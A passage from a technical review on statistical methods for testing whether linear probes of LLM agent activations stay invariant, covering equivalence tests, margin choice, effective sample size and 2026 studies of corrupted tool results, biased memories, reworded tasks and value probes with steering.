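### Testing whether an effect is small

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that there is an effect large enough to matter, and the data have to rule it out. The method comes from drug research, where a company may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Lakens describes the most common version, two one-sided tests:

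1. Choose a margin m, the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Test whether the data rule out a true effect of −m or lower.
3. Test whether they rule out a true effect of m or higher.
4. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, conclude that the effect lies between −m and m.

The two one-sided tests give the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true effect can't be both above m and below −m.

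For the swap test, d has a standard error of about 0.099, so the 90% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.22. This passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.25 but not 0.20. The interval for the fixed-action replay is narrower, about −0.10 to 0.14, and passes with a margin of 0.15 but not 0.10. Sun and Kazakov didn't run equivalence tests, so these conclusions are calculated from their results. They also apply to the average over all pairs. Under the assumptions used earlier, even passing at 0.25 rules out only effects above about 0.8 among the exposed pairs.

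An effect can be statistically significant and still fall inside the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models. The largest was 4.8 percentage points, within the margin of 10, so *NOLLI* counted the languages as equally difficult. A result can also be neither significant nor equivalent, as in the swap test at a margin of 0.20, and this leaves the question open.

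Equivalence tests need slightly larger samples than ordinary ones. When there is no true effect, a study can fail at either end of the margin. To keep the total failure rate at 20%, each end may fail in 10% of studies, which replaces the 0.84 in the earlier calculation with 1.28:

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.28)² / m² ≈ 8.56 / m²

According to Lakens, a test with a margin of 0.2 needs 429 people in each of two independent groups, while a paired design needs half that number of pairs, or about 214. The last column of the table assumes that 27% of runs are exposed and that the analysis uses only those runs.

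| Effect or margin (d) | Pairs to detect an effect this large | Exposed pairs to show that the effect is smaller | Total runs for that many exposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 31 | 34 | 130 |
| 0.25 | 126 | 137 | 510 |
| 0.20 | 196 | 214 | 800 |
| 0.10 | 785 | 856 | 3,200 |

With only 32 exposed pairs, the 90% interval extends about 0.29 on either side of the estimate, so the study can't rule out a shift of 0.25 even if the average shift is exactly zero. The numbers in the table assume a true effect of zero. If the true d were 0.06, a margin of 0.20 would require about 315 exposed pairs rather than 214, because the true effect would be closer to the margin.

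### How to justify a margin

The swap test passes at 0.25 and fails at 0.20, so its result depends on the choice of cutoff. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) had the same problem when it compared ways of routing text through parts of a language model. At a margin of 0.02 in the model's loss (its average prediction error), 5 of 10 pairs of designs counted as equivalent, and at 0.03 all 10 did.

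The best reason for choosing a particular margin is a practical consequence. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre line. Patients say they feel slightly better, rather than the same, when their rating improves by about 9 millimetres, so a smaller difference is arguably unimportant. For a probe used as a monitor, the consequence could be false alarms. Suppose that the scores of harmless episodes follow a bell curve and that the alarm threshold flags 1% of them. If a change in the input raised every score by 0.27 standard deviations, the false alarm rate would double to 2%. A developer who could tolerate a rate of 2%, but no higher, would have a reason to set the margin at 0.27 standard deviations.

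Another approach compares the margin with differences known to matter. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points to test whether its top group of models performed alike, because the next group was 30 to 48 points away. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which was about 0.2 standard deviations and less than the typical disagreement between human raters.

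Researchers often choose a margin based on the sample size they can collect. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) used 0.2 standard deviations because 0.1 would have needed an impractically large sample. Lakens accepts this when there is no theoretical or practical basis for a margin, but warns that such a test doesn't show that the effect is too small to matter. A related rule for replications sets the margin at the effect that the original study had only 33% power to detect. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited* used this rule to re-examine a finding about electrical brain stimulation. A test using this margin can show that an earlier study was too small to reliably detect the effect it reported, so it is of little use for the swap test, which reported no effect.

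A margin must also be narrower than the effect it is meant to rule out. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested for equivalence within 5 percentage points, which was also its threshold for an effect of preference. It acknowledges that passing the test therefore doesn't rule out an effect of that size.

Positive controls offer a simple check on the margin, which is too wide if they pass. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, a different kind of router changed the loss by 0.033 (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041). This control failed at margins of 0.02 and 0.03, as it should, but would have passed at 0.05, a generous margin that the paper also tried.

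The swap test does badly on this check. The positive control, the emptied result, had a d of 0.00 when scored like the swap, by distance from the reference graph. With about 103 pairs, its 90% interval would be roughly −0.16 to 0.16, so it would pass a margin of 0.20, which the swap itself fails. Sun and Kazakov also compared each decoded graph with the reference graph of a randomly chosen other task, and this raised the distance by a d of only 0.19. A margin of 0.25 is wider than that difference, so a probe could pass on this measure even if its output fitted the wrong task almost as well as the right one.

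Another weakness of standardised margins is that they loosen as the data get noisier. In the swap test, a d of 0.25 corresponds to about 0.65 links, because the changes had a standard deviation of about 2.6 links. In an agent that behaved more consistently, the same d might correspond to a tenth of a link. Lakens recommends setting the margin in raw units when this is a problem. It usually is for a probe, since a developer cares how many links the probe gets wrong.

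### Averages and individual readings

All these tests concern an average, which can hide large changes in individual readings. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines the claim that a compressed model performs as well as the original. In one experiment, two methods of compressing the same model gave accuracies only 0.58 percentage points apart on 1,000 maths problems, but one version alone solved 9.1% of the problems and the other alone solved 8.5%. Of 1,707 comparisons from public records, 145 showed exactly equal accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models got different problems right.

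Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance, or with the item-by-item results a reader would need to run the test.

The number of items an equivalence test needs depends on how often the two models disagree. If each item is scored right or wrong, the difference between the models on one item is −1, 0 or 1. When the average difference is near zero, the standard deviation of these differences is roughly the square root of the share of items on which the models disagree. That share was 17.66% for the maths problems. Singh calculates that a margin of 2 percentage points would need 2,730 items, but uses 0.84 where Lakens's formula has 1.28. With 0.84, each one-sided test has 80% power, so both succeed only about 60% of the time when there is no true difference. With 1.28, the requirement is about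 3,780 items.

A stricter test of invariance would count how many individual readings move by more than the allowed amount. If no reading does so in n independent episodes, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. With no failures in 32 exposed episodes, the probe could still fail in up to about 9% of cases. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 episodes without a failure.

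The limit for individual readings can't sensibly be tighter than the variation between identical runs. If identical runs often exceeded the limit, every probe would fail. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tool-use tasks with no change to the input. The sequences of tools were similar (0.87 on average, where 1 means identical), but the arguments passed to them overlapped less, at 0.69. The variation in arguments had no significant relation to whether the agent succeeded. The limit for an average can be tighter, because with enough pairs the average can be measured to any precision, as long as the noise doesn't consistently shift readings in one direction.

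A null result can also depend on which output the researchers examine. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 paired trials, their answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, and an equivalence test bounded the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. Two controls make this null result much more informative. A model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones in the same test. A linear probe detected the alterations from the activations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the information was available to report.

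One of the eight models gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. But its confidence in that answer separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. An output that hardly ever varies will pass almost any equivalence test. Sun and Kazakov's decoded graphs are thresholded, so the underlying scores could fail an equivalence test that the graphs passed.

### What counts as one observation

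Every sample-size formula so far assumes independent observations, but pairs of calls from the same run are not independent. They share a customer, a conversation and many activations, and if the agent takes an unusual path, many pairs change together. A few long runs can also dominate the data, because a run with 12 calls contributes 66 pairs while a run with two calls contributes one.

The usual correction estimates how many independent observations the data are worth. If N observations come in groups of k, and two observations from the same group have a correlation of ρ, then

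effective N = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Sun and Kazakov's 1,129 pairs came from 105 runs, or about 11 pairs per run. If the correlation within runs were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the pairs would carry about as much information as 290 independent pairs, or as much as 105 if the correlation were 1.

Treating dependent pairs as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow, which produces false discoveries in an ordinary test and false claims of invariance in an equivalence test. With 105 independent runs and an average shift of zero, the 90% interval would be about ±0.16. Counting 1,129 pairs as independent would shrink it to ±0.05, so a probe might appear to be invariant within a margin that the data can't support.

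Sun and Kazakov mostly avoided this problem. They resampled whole runs to calculate intervals for their probe's accuracy, and the swap test used one number per run. On other benchmarks, they grouped runs by task. They left out one extension to airline tasks because it had only 13 distinct tasks and they had required 15. Even different retail tasks may not be fully independent, though, since most follow the same pattern.

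Repeating an experiment on the same tasks has limited value for the same reason. With 100 tasks, ten swaps in each and a correlation of 0.5 between swaps in the same task, 1,000 swaps provide about as much information as 180 independent ones. Yagubyan's 1,140 runs cover only 19 tasks, and the paper acknowledges that a model treating tasks as a random sample would have been more appropriate. A test can also group results too much. *The Deterministic Horizon* ran its equivalence test on three averages, one per run, despite having results for 5,000 individual problems. It couldn't run the stronger paired test because it had no record of which result in one condition matched which in the other.

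Re-dividing the same data into training and test sets doesn't create new observations. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained linear probes on pure noise, using five random divisions of each dataset. When they treated the five results as independent, a test that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them 22 to 37% of the time. Averaging the five results and using the textbook standard error still gave too many false positives, because cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation) makes the AUROC more variable than the textbook formula assumes. Multiplying the standard error by 1.4 brought the rate below 5% in every valid setting.

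### A detectability threshold for linear probes

Hai and Li mainly asked when a failure to find social bias with a linear probe is informative. They studied texts about people, only some of which mention an attribute such as gender. A probe predicts from the model's activations which of two groups a text belongs to. If few texts mention the attribute, the probe will do badly no matter how clearly the model represents it.

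Their theory has three main quantities: the share α of texts that mention the attribute, the number n of texts held out for testing, and the separation s between the two groups. The separation is the distance between the groups' average activations, measured relative to the spread within each group. The theory assumes that the activations in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that neutral texts fall halfway between the groups and carry no information about the label. The best possible AUROC is then

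AUROC(α) = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The three terms cover the three kinds of pair that the probe may have to rank. Both texts mention the attribute with probability α², and the probe can then use the full separation. If only one does, it has half the separation to work with. If neither does, it can only guess.

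For a probe with no signal, the AUROC has a standard error of about 1/√(3n) when the two groups are equally large. A probe's expected advantage over 0.5 has to exceed this by enough to give a significant result with the desired power. When the advantage is small, this gives a minimum share of informative texts:

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here z₁ sets the false-positive rate (1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%) and z₂ sets the power (0.84 for 80%, 0 for 50%). Below α*, Hai and Li would expect a null result whether or not the model represents the attribute, and they recommend reporting the test as underpowered rather than the model as unbiased.

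The theory was tested on six models (four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. When every text mentioned the attribute, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. With 300 texts and 30% mentioning the attribute, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. A single estimate of s for each combination predicted the AUROC at nine values of α with a typical error of 0.015.

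The separations in these models were 8 or more, too large for the short formula to apply. The share of informative texts limited the probes instead, and the threshold became approximately 1.645/√(3n) at 50% power, whatever the separation. With 300 texts, about 5 to 6% must therefore mention the attribute. The short formula would give about 2% for a separation of 8.3, which is far too low. For 80% power, the full formula requires about 9%. Real probes need a larger share than this, because the threshold assumes the best possible probe and the probes in these models had to learn from limited data. In simulations with known separations, the probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical share.

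The assumption about neutral texts was also partly wrong, because a probe could perfectly distinguish stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones in texts that never mentioned gender. Hai and Li gave neutral texts random labels, which kept this from affecting their main results. In ordinary data, though, the labels may well follow the stereotypes, which would make a weak result even harder to interpret.

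The threshold is for detecting a signal with bias probes, and it doesn't show how large a sample would establish that a probe is invariant. But texts that don't mention the attribute dilute the signal, just as unexposed pairs do in the swap test. In both cases, halving the informative share roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect a small effect.

Their standard error also allows a rough reading of the "drift AUROC" of 0.554 that Sun and Kazakov report for the swap. This AUROC apparently measures how well distance from the reference separates swapped runs from clean ones. With 103 runs of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.04, so a test would have 80% power only if the AUROC were about 0.60 or higher. This is approximate because it treats the runs as unpaired, when they were paired. For the emptied result, the drift AUROC was 0.545, slightly closer to chance.

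## Corrupted tool results, biased memories and reworded tasks

Sun and Kazakov changed one ID in one tool result. Other experiments on agents have changed much more, including the numbers a calculation returns, the agent's stored memories of a user, and the wording of the whole task. They mostly measured the agent's behavior, but two of the studies also examined activations.

### Corrupted results

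Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what tools returned to 14 models and recorded how often the models carried the false content into their final answers. The tools were a web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that summarises documents) and a code executor that runs the agent's arithmetic. The two main corruption conditions, P1 and P2, differ from tool to tool:

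| Tool | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | A real value that used to be right or is easy to confuse with the right one | The right answer to an unrelated question |
| Sub-agent | A false claim replaces one of the summary's main claims | A false claim joins the original ones |
| Code executor | Every number grows or shrinks by a factor of 1.01 to 2 | Every number grows or shrinks by a factor of 2.01 to 101 |

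The code executor is the only case where P2 is just a larger version of P1. Yang and colleagues also reversed the sign of the numbers in half of the code executor problems. On average, the models adopted 35.5% of the P1 results and 24.5% of the P2 results.

They then trained linear probes on three open-weight models, using only the code executor. The probes read the residual stream at the last token before the agent resumes writing after its first tool result. One group of runs contained correct results that the agent accepted, and the other contained P1 or P2 results that it adopted, so the agent trusted the tool in both. The probes separated the two groups almost perfectly:

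| Model | Layer | Runs with a correct result | Runs with a corrupted result | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 47 | 300 | 711 | 0.997 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 | 248 | 736 | 0.993 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 43 | 300 | 236 | 1.000 |

If the agent copies the corrupted number into its next call, the reading from a probe of call dependencies on the same activations shouldn't change. Yang and colleagues didn't train such a probe, but their result shows that a changed value can be clearly detectable in an agent's activations even when the agent treats it as it would a correct one. A steady reading from the dependency probe therefore wouldn't mean that the activations were unchanged.

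### Surface cues and selected runs

The trace might come from superficial cues rather than from the model recognising a wrong answer. The answer to one problem, the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, is 7.047 to three decimal places. If the agent's code prints 7.047 and the executor multiplies it by 1.37, the agent sees 9.65439. A probe could detect the extra digits without any information about logarithms. Code that prints its inputs next to the answer would also reveal the corruption, because the executor alters every number in the output and the printed inputs would no longer match the question. Reversed signs are a third cue, since the correct answers to half of the problems (those on logarithms, powers and remainders) are always positive.

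Reversed signs can't explain much of the result, because Gemma-4-31B never adopted a P1 result with a reversed sign and its probe had the highest score. The other cues could still explain it. The high score at layer 7 of GPT-OSS-20B would fit a simple cue, since early layers tend to carry information about the text's surface. A classifier trained on the text of the results would show how much such cues can explain, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

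The argument about stability would hold even if the probe detected only a surface cue, because the activations would still have changed. Selection bias in the groups would be more damaging, because the probe might then be separating kinds of problem rather than correct and corrupted results. The groups do contain different mixes of operations. Gemma-4-31B adopted no P1 results for addition or remainders, and logarithms and powers supplied about 135 of its 184 adopted P1 results but only a third of the correct group. Yang and colleagues kept all runs of the same problem together when splitting the data into training and test sets. This stops a probe from memorising individual problems, but not from learning which operations are common in each group.

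Even so, the choice of problems alone can't account for scores this high. For Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, the correct group includes all 300 problems, so every corrupted run has a counterpart with the same question and a correct result. A probe that recognised only the question would give both the same score. Each problem had three runs per corruption level, which limits how concentrated the adopted runs can be on a few problems. Given the published counts, such a probe could reach an AUROC of at most about 0.78 for Qwen3-30B and 0.91 for Gemma-4-31B. Anything above these limits must come from what happened within the runs, most plausibly the altered numbers.

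It is less clear whether the models use this information. Yang and colleagues averaged the difference between activations after corrupted and correct results, then added a multiple of this average to the activations while the agent worked on 100 new problems with P1 results. In Qwen3-30B, a small push towards "corrupted" reduced adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy from 23% to 29%. In Gemma-4-31B, the same push lowered accuracy from 17% to 7%, while a push twice as large in the opposite direction raised it to 36%. If the direction worked as a simple warning signal, pushing away from "corrupted" should not have raised Gemma's accuracy.

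Another way to check whether a probe detects errors in general is to test it on a kind of error that was absent from its training data. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that probes on middle layers can transfer to new types of error. But those probes detect mistakes in the calls a model makes, not in the results it receives.

### Memories that change a tool call

Many agents store facts about their users and add them to later prompts. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether memories of a user's private habits affect unrelated professional tasks. In one scenario, an agent with a stored memory that the user likes to skim novels has to merge a large product catalogue and choose between "quick" and "comprehensive" validation. The memory makes a model more likely to choose "quick", even though it is irrelevant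 to how thoroughly the catalogue should be checked.

The benchmark has 105 of these scenarios, covering five traits, such as impatience and thrift. Each comes with five or six biased memories and a set of neutral ones similar in format, length and detail. The neutral set shows how much the agent's choices change when it receives any personal memories at all. The ID swap lacked this kind of baseline. Across eight models, biased memories shifted 38 to 83% of the critical arguments towards a worse value, compared with 5 to 12% for neutral memories. These are worst-case rates, because Dabas and colleagues refined each scenario over four rounds to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. They don't estimate how often drift happens in ordinary use.

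They looked at activations in Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote the beginning of the tool call themselves, up to the critical argument, so that the next token would decide between the good value and the bad one. Their analysis then had three steps:

1. For each trait, instruct the model explicitly to act on it or to do the opposite, and take the difference between the average activations. Call this direction v.
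2. Remove the instructions and record the activation with no memories, with neutral memories and with biased ones.
3. Measure how far the memories move the activation along v.

The measurement in the last step is

π = (h(memories) − h(no memories)) · v / |v|

where |v| is the length of v. This is the change in the reading of a linear probe with weights v/|v|. Biased memories moved it further than neutral ones for all five traits, and the gap grew through the middle and late layers. Stories about a user's private life therefore shifted the model in the same direction as a direct order to be hasty or cheap.

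Dabas and colleagues then took the 66 scenarios in which biased memories had changed the call and pushed the activations the opposite way at layers 40 to 79. This restored the correct argument in 49 of them (74%). They calculated each scenario's direction from the other scenarios for the same trait, so it couldn't encode that scenario's answer. The model always chose its most likely token, so lucky sampling can't explain the result. But Dabas and colleagues don't compare it with a push of the same strength in a random direction. When an argument has only two or three possible values, almost any disturbance might restore some of the correct ones. They also don't report whether the push spoils calls that were already correct.

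Shared words explain part of the drift. Replacing words in the memories that also appeared in the tool's options, such as "quick", reduced the excess over neutral memories from 0.331 to 0.237. In another test, each scenario was given biased memories that came from a different scenario and shared no words with the request. 85% of the drift remained in Gemini-3.1-Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. The activation measurements weren't repeated with these memories, so some of the movement along v may also reflect shared vocabulary.

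Whether a probe's reading should change in these scenarios depends on what the probe tracks. The reading should change if the probe tracks what the model is inclined to do, since the model's choice has changed, but not if it tracks which validation mode would work better, since the catalogue needs the same checks whoever asks for them. If the second kind of reading changed anyway, the probe might be unreliable, or the model's own estimate might have changed and the probe might be tracking it correctly. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter would need to measure how well the model's estimates match real outcomes, with and without the memories.

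### Rewording the task

In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) made five kinds of edits to questions from two sets of maths problems and one set of factual questions, then compared the agents' answers and written reasoning with those for the original questions. They call paraphrases and synonym substitutions "meaning-bearing" because these edits alter words that carry meaning, and class reordered clauses, new formatting and irrelevant added sentences as changes of presentation. None of the five is supposed to change the question's meaning or correct answer, so a probe of the task's content should ideally give the same output for the original and every rewrite.

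Agents changed their final answers more often after meaning-bearing rewrites than after other edits. When Zhang and Guo matched the two groups for the number of characters changed, the difference averaged 19.7 percentage points over 68 combinations of model, benchmark and prompting method. Without matching, it was 18.9 points. The number of characters changed was a poor predictor of the effect, since adding an irrelevant sentence changed about as many characters as a paraphrase did.

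There are good reasons to doubt the size of this gap. Fixed rules produced the presentation changes, but a small model wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and another model checked that they kept the question's meaning. If some paraphrases changed the meaning anyway, the agent was right to change its answer. When a second model judged a sample of 1,486 decisions, its agreement with the first was only moderate (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the gap was positive in just 20 of 36 combinations. On a model that Zhang and Guo had kept out of the original analysis, the gap averaged 1.1 points in the settings where they had predicted it.

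The new model's first action was about equally stable after both kinds of edit, but its later reasoning moved further from the original after meaning-bearing rewrites. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity was lower after these rewrites than after the other edits by 0.056 at the second step, 0.093 at the third and 0.088 at the fourth. The rewrites also disrupted 0.17 more steps on average. These figures are differences between the two kinds of edit, so they don't measure how far either one moved the agent in total. In the original ten models, the difference in disrupted steps was clear only for GSM8K, the simpler of the two sets of maths problems.

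Zhang and Guo suggest that the agent's "intermediate representations" are already separating while its actions still look the same. That may be right, but they compared only text and recorded no activations.

### Replanning as a confound

An agent that reasons differently after a change may also call different tools, and this makes a probe's readings hard to compare. Let y be what the agent writes after the original input x, and y′ what it writes after the changed input T(x). The probe's score at a later step depends on both the input and the agent's own text, so its change has two parts:

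s(T(x), y′) − s(x, y) = [s(T(x), y) − s(x, y)] + [s(T(x), y′) − s(T(x), y)]

The first bracket is the direct effect of the changed input, with the agent's text held fixed, and the second is the effect of replanning. When the agent generates freely, an experimenter can measure only their total.

Suppose the customer with the wrong-coloured lamp rewords her request, and the agent now looks up her account by email instead of by name. The email lookup fails, so the agent then tries her name. This adds a call, so the third call of the new run does the job of the second call of the old one. A probe of call dependencies should give different readings because the dependencies have changed, and counting this as a failure of invariance would penalise the probe for being accurate. The change in dependencies can also offset an error that the rewording causes in the probe, making the probe appear stable.

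Agents often replan after larger changes. Nearly all the models in Yang and colleagues' study called the code executor more often when its results were corrupted. Sun and Kazakov emptied a tool result to make the agent change its plan, so any shift in the readings could come from the missing text, the new plan or both.

Comparing only the runs where the agent acted the same way before and after the change doesn't solve the problem, because it selects the runs that the change affected least. Larger changes also leave fewer such runs. The published rates imply that Gemma-4-31B adopted 184 of 900 P1 results and 52 of 900 P2 results, so a test restricted to adopted results would have the least data where the corruption was greatest.

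Dabas and colleagues wrote the start of the tool call for the model, which isolates the direct effect of the input change. Sun and Kazakov's replay with fixed actions does much the same. With either method, the larger the change, the more likely it is that the model is reading an action it would never have taken.

None of these three studies tests a frozen value probe on changes of increasing size. Yang and colleagues varied their corruption from 1% to a factor of 101, but they trained their probe on the corrupted results and pooled P1 with P2. Dabas and colleagues came closer to a frozen probe by learning a direction from instructions and applying it to memories. They also varied the share of biased memories from 0 to 100%, but measured the effect only in the tool calls, where a small share caused nearly the full drift. Zhang and Guo measured the size of every edit but used no probe. *Do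 Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) uses a design better suited to the question. It trains a probe on ordinary runs, then tests whether the probe can predict the correctness of the agent's actions under adversarial conditions.

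## Probes of how good an action is, in navigation and shopping agents

To check whether a probe reads action values correctly, researchers need true values that don't come from the probe or the agent's choice. Luo and colleagues calculated such values in two simulated environments and trained linear probes to read them from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The probes often ranked the available actions correctly when the model chose a worse one. The tests used new maps and new shopping tasks, but not inputs that differed greatly from the training data.

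### Two ways to calculate an action's value

With R for the final reward and π for the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions), the value of an action a in a state s is

Q(s, a) = E[R | take a in s, then follow π]

In WebShop, a simulated shop, Luo and colleagues estimated this from 40 continuations per product. The agent searches, clicks on products and buys one, and the reward runs from 0 to 1 depending on how well the purchase matches the request. At each choice between products, they compared the product the model would click with up to two others it often picked in 48 random samples. They left out searches because nobody can list every possible search in advance.

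The average reward over 40 continuations is noisy. If, for illustration, rewards had a standard deviation of 0.4, these averages would rank two products whose true values differed by 0.05 in the wrong order about 29% of the time.

The other environment, Grid, is a 5×5 map with hidden obstacles. The agent sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. It has 24 steps to reach the goal. Here the value is a distance:

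V(s, a) = −d(sₐ, g)

where sₐ is the cell that the move leads to, g is the goal, and d is the shortest path on the map seen so far, with unseen cells counted as free. Unlike the WebShop values, these don't depend on how skilled the model is. They can be too optimistic about the real map, since an unseen obstacle may block the best-looking route, but they use only what the agent could know.

### Ranking the actions

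In Grid, the probe uses the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict a value for each of the four moves. In WebShop, the probe averages the activations over the tokens of each product's ID in the list of allowed clicks, then predicts which of two products is better from the difference between their averages. Both probes use activations from the prompt, before the model has written anything.

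Luo and colleagues sorted the test states by whether the model chose the best action and whether the probe ranked it first:

| Environment and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
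| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

The probes were therefore right in at least 97.9% of Grid states, while the models chose correctly in 41 to 64%. In WebShop, the probes were right in 80 to 84% of states and the models in 49 to 55%. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation.

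They stress that the probe is right and the model wrong much more often than the reverse. The difference between those two rates always equals the probe's accuracy minus the model's, so it isn't separate evidence. A more informative result is that the WebShop probes did about as well when the model chose badly as when it chose well. For Qwen2.5-32B, the probe was right in 79% of the states where the model was wrong and 81% of those where the model was right.

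The table doesn't show how bad the errors were. In WebShop, picking a product worth 0.50 over one worth 0.51 counts as much as picking one worth nothing.

The evidence that the models themselves compute these values is also weaker. Sun and Kazakov compared their probe with one trained on the same model with random weights, but Luo and colleagues report no such control. They compare their probes only with simple rules based on straight-line distance in Grid and on overlap between the product's description and the request in WebShop. A probe might therefore be computing the answer itself from simpler information, such as the positions of obstacles. That would weaken the claim that a model computes the right answer and then fails to act on it, though it matters little to someone who only wants accurate readings.

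### Why behaviour can't be the only check

The Grid probe for Qwen2.5-7B was right 98% of the time, but its top-ranked move matched the model's actual move in at most 40% of states. Scoring the probe by how often it matched the model's behavior would therefore make it look poor. The same test would give a perfect score to a probe that always predicted the model's next move, even though that probe would identify the best move in only 41% of states.

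After a large change to the input, the probe, the agent or both may also go wrong, so an experimenter has to recalculate the values for the changed input. This takes little compute in Grid, but in WebShop it requires another 40 continuations per product, because changing the prompt can also affect what the model does later. Preference probes differ because choices partly define a preference.

### Blocked and free cells

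Luo and colleagues also made pairs of Grid prompts that differ only in whether a particular cell is blocked or free. They kept the pairs in which this difference changed the remaining distance to the goal for at least one other move.

One of their example maps shows how such a pair would work. The agent is at [1,1], the goal is at [1,4], and the cell in between at [1,2] turns out to be blocked:

| Move | Steps left afterwards if [1,2] is free | Steps left afterwards if [1,2] is blocked |
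|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | Not possible |
| Right | 4 | 4 |
| Left | 4 | 4 |
| Down | 4 | 6 |

An accurate probe's estimate should increase by two steps for moving down and stay the same for moving left or right, so the pair tests both sensitivity and invariance. The pair also distinguishes real distance from straight-line distance, which is 4 for all three remaining moves even when the cell is blocked.

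Luo and colleagues used the pairs to develop a steering method and don't report how accurately the probe's readings changed, though they could check this without new prompts. The pairs they discarded would also be useful. If [1,2] is free and the cell below the agent is blocked instead, the distances for up, left and right stay the same. The edit to the prompt is just as large, so a probe that reacted to any new obstacle would fail this test.

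However, these edits are small. They move one pair of coordinates from the list of free cells to the list of obstacles and change one letter in the description of the agent's surroundings. A good result would show that the probe responds to a relevant change, but not that it stays valid when much of the input changes in irrelevant ways.

### Steering with the probe and with natural changes

If a model uses the value that a probe reads, changing that value inside the model might change its choice. Luo and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One adds to the activation along the probe's own direction, by just enough to give the desired reading. The other, which they call Natural Value Transport (NVT), learns how activations tend to change when values change. For each training pair i, let Δvᵢ be the difference in value and Δhᵢ the difference in activation. NVT finds the matrix B that minimises

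Σᵢ wᵢ |Δhᵢ − B Δvᵢ|² + λ|B|²

where wᵢ weights the pairs and λ penalises large entries in B. To change the value by δv, it adds B δv to the activation. In Grid, the pairs are the blocked and free prompts, and Δvᵢ comes from the probe's readings. In WebShop, they are two products on the same page, with values estimated from the continuations.

A probe can recover a value perfectly even when steering along its direction works poorly. Suppose an activation has two entries, v + n and n, where v is the value and n is unrelated variation. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers v exactly. When v rises by 1, the activation naturally moves by (1, 0), but the smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 is (0.5, −0.5). A later layer that used only the first entry would receive half the natural change.

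Luo and colleagues increased the strength of each edit and measured how much it raised the model's log-probability of the action the probe scored higher, relative to the alternative. The calibrated probe edit had little effect at any layer. When they made it as large as the NVT edit, it worked at some layers, but not consistently across the two environments. The NVT edit had a more consistent effect in the later layers, and neither random directions nor scrambled versions of NVT reproduced that effect.

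Weak steering therefore shows only that changing the probe's reading in this way, at this layer, isn't enough to change the choice. The probe may still read the value correctly. The model may also still use the value, because other layers may carry the same information. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-OSS-20B's activations on one map with those from a map where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, but replacing them at all layers always did.

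Successful steering also doesn't prove that NVT works through value. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that blocking a cell changes more than the value of the moves. In WebShop, the better product may also match the wording of the request more closely, so the learned direction could partly encode relevance.

They then used the probe to pick the better action and NVT to push the model towards it throughout each episode. The outcome is the success rate in Grid and the average reward in WebShop:

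| Environment and model | Outcome without steering | Outcome with steering | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.140 | 0.300 | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.580 | 0.640 | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.590 | 0.680 | 37.3% |
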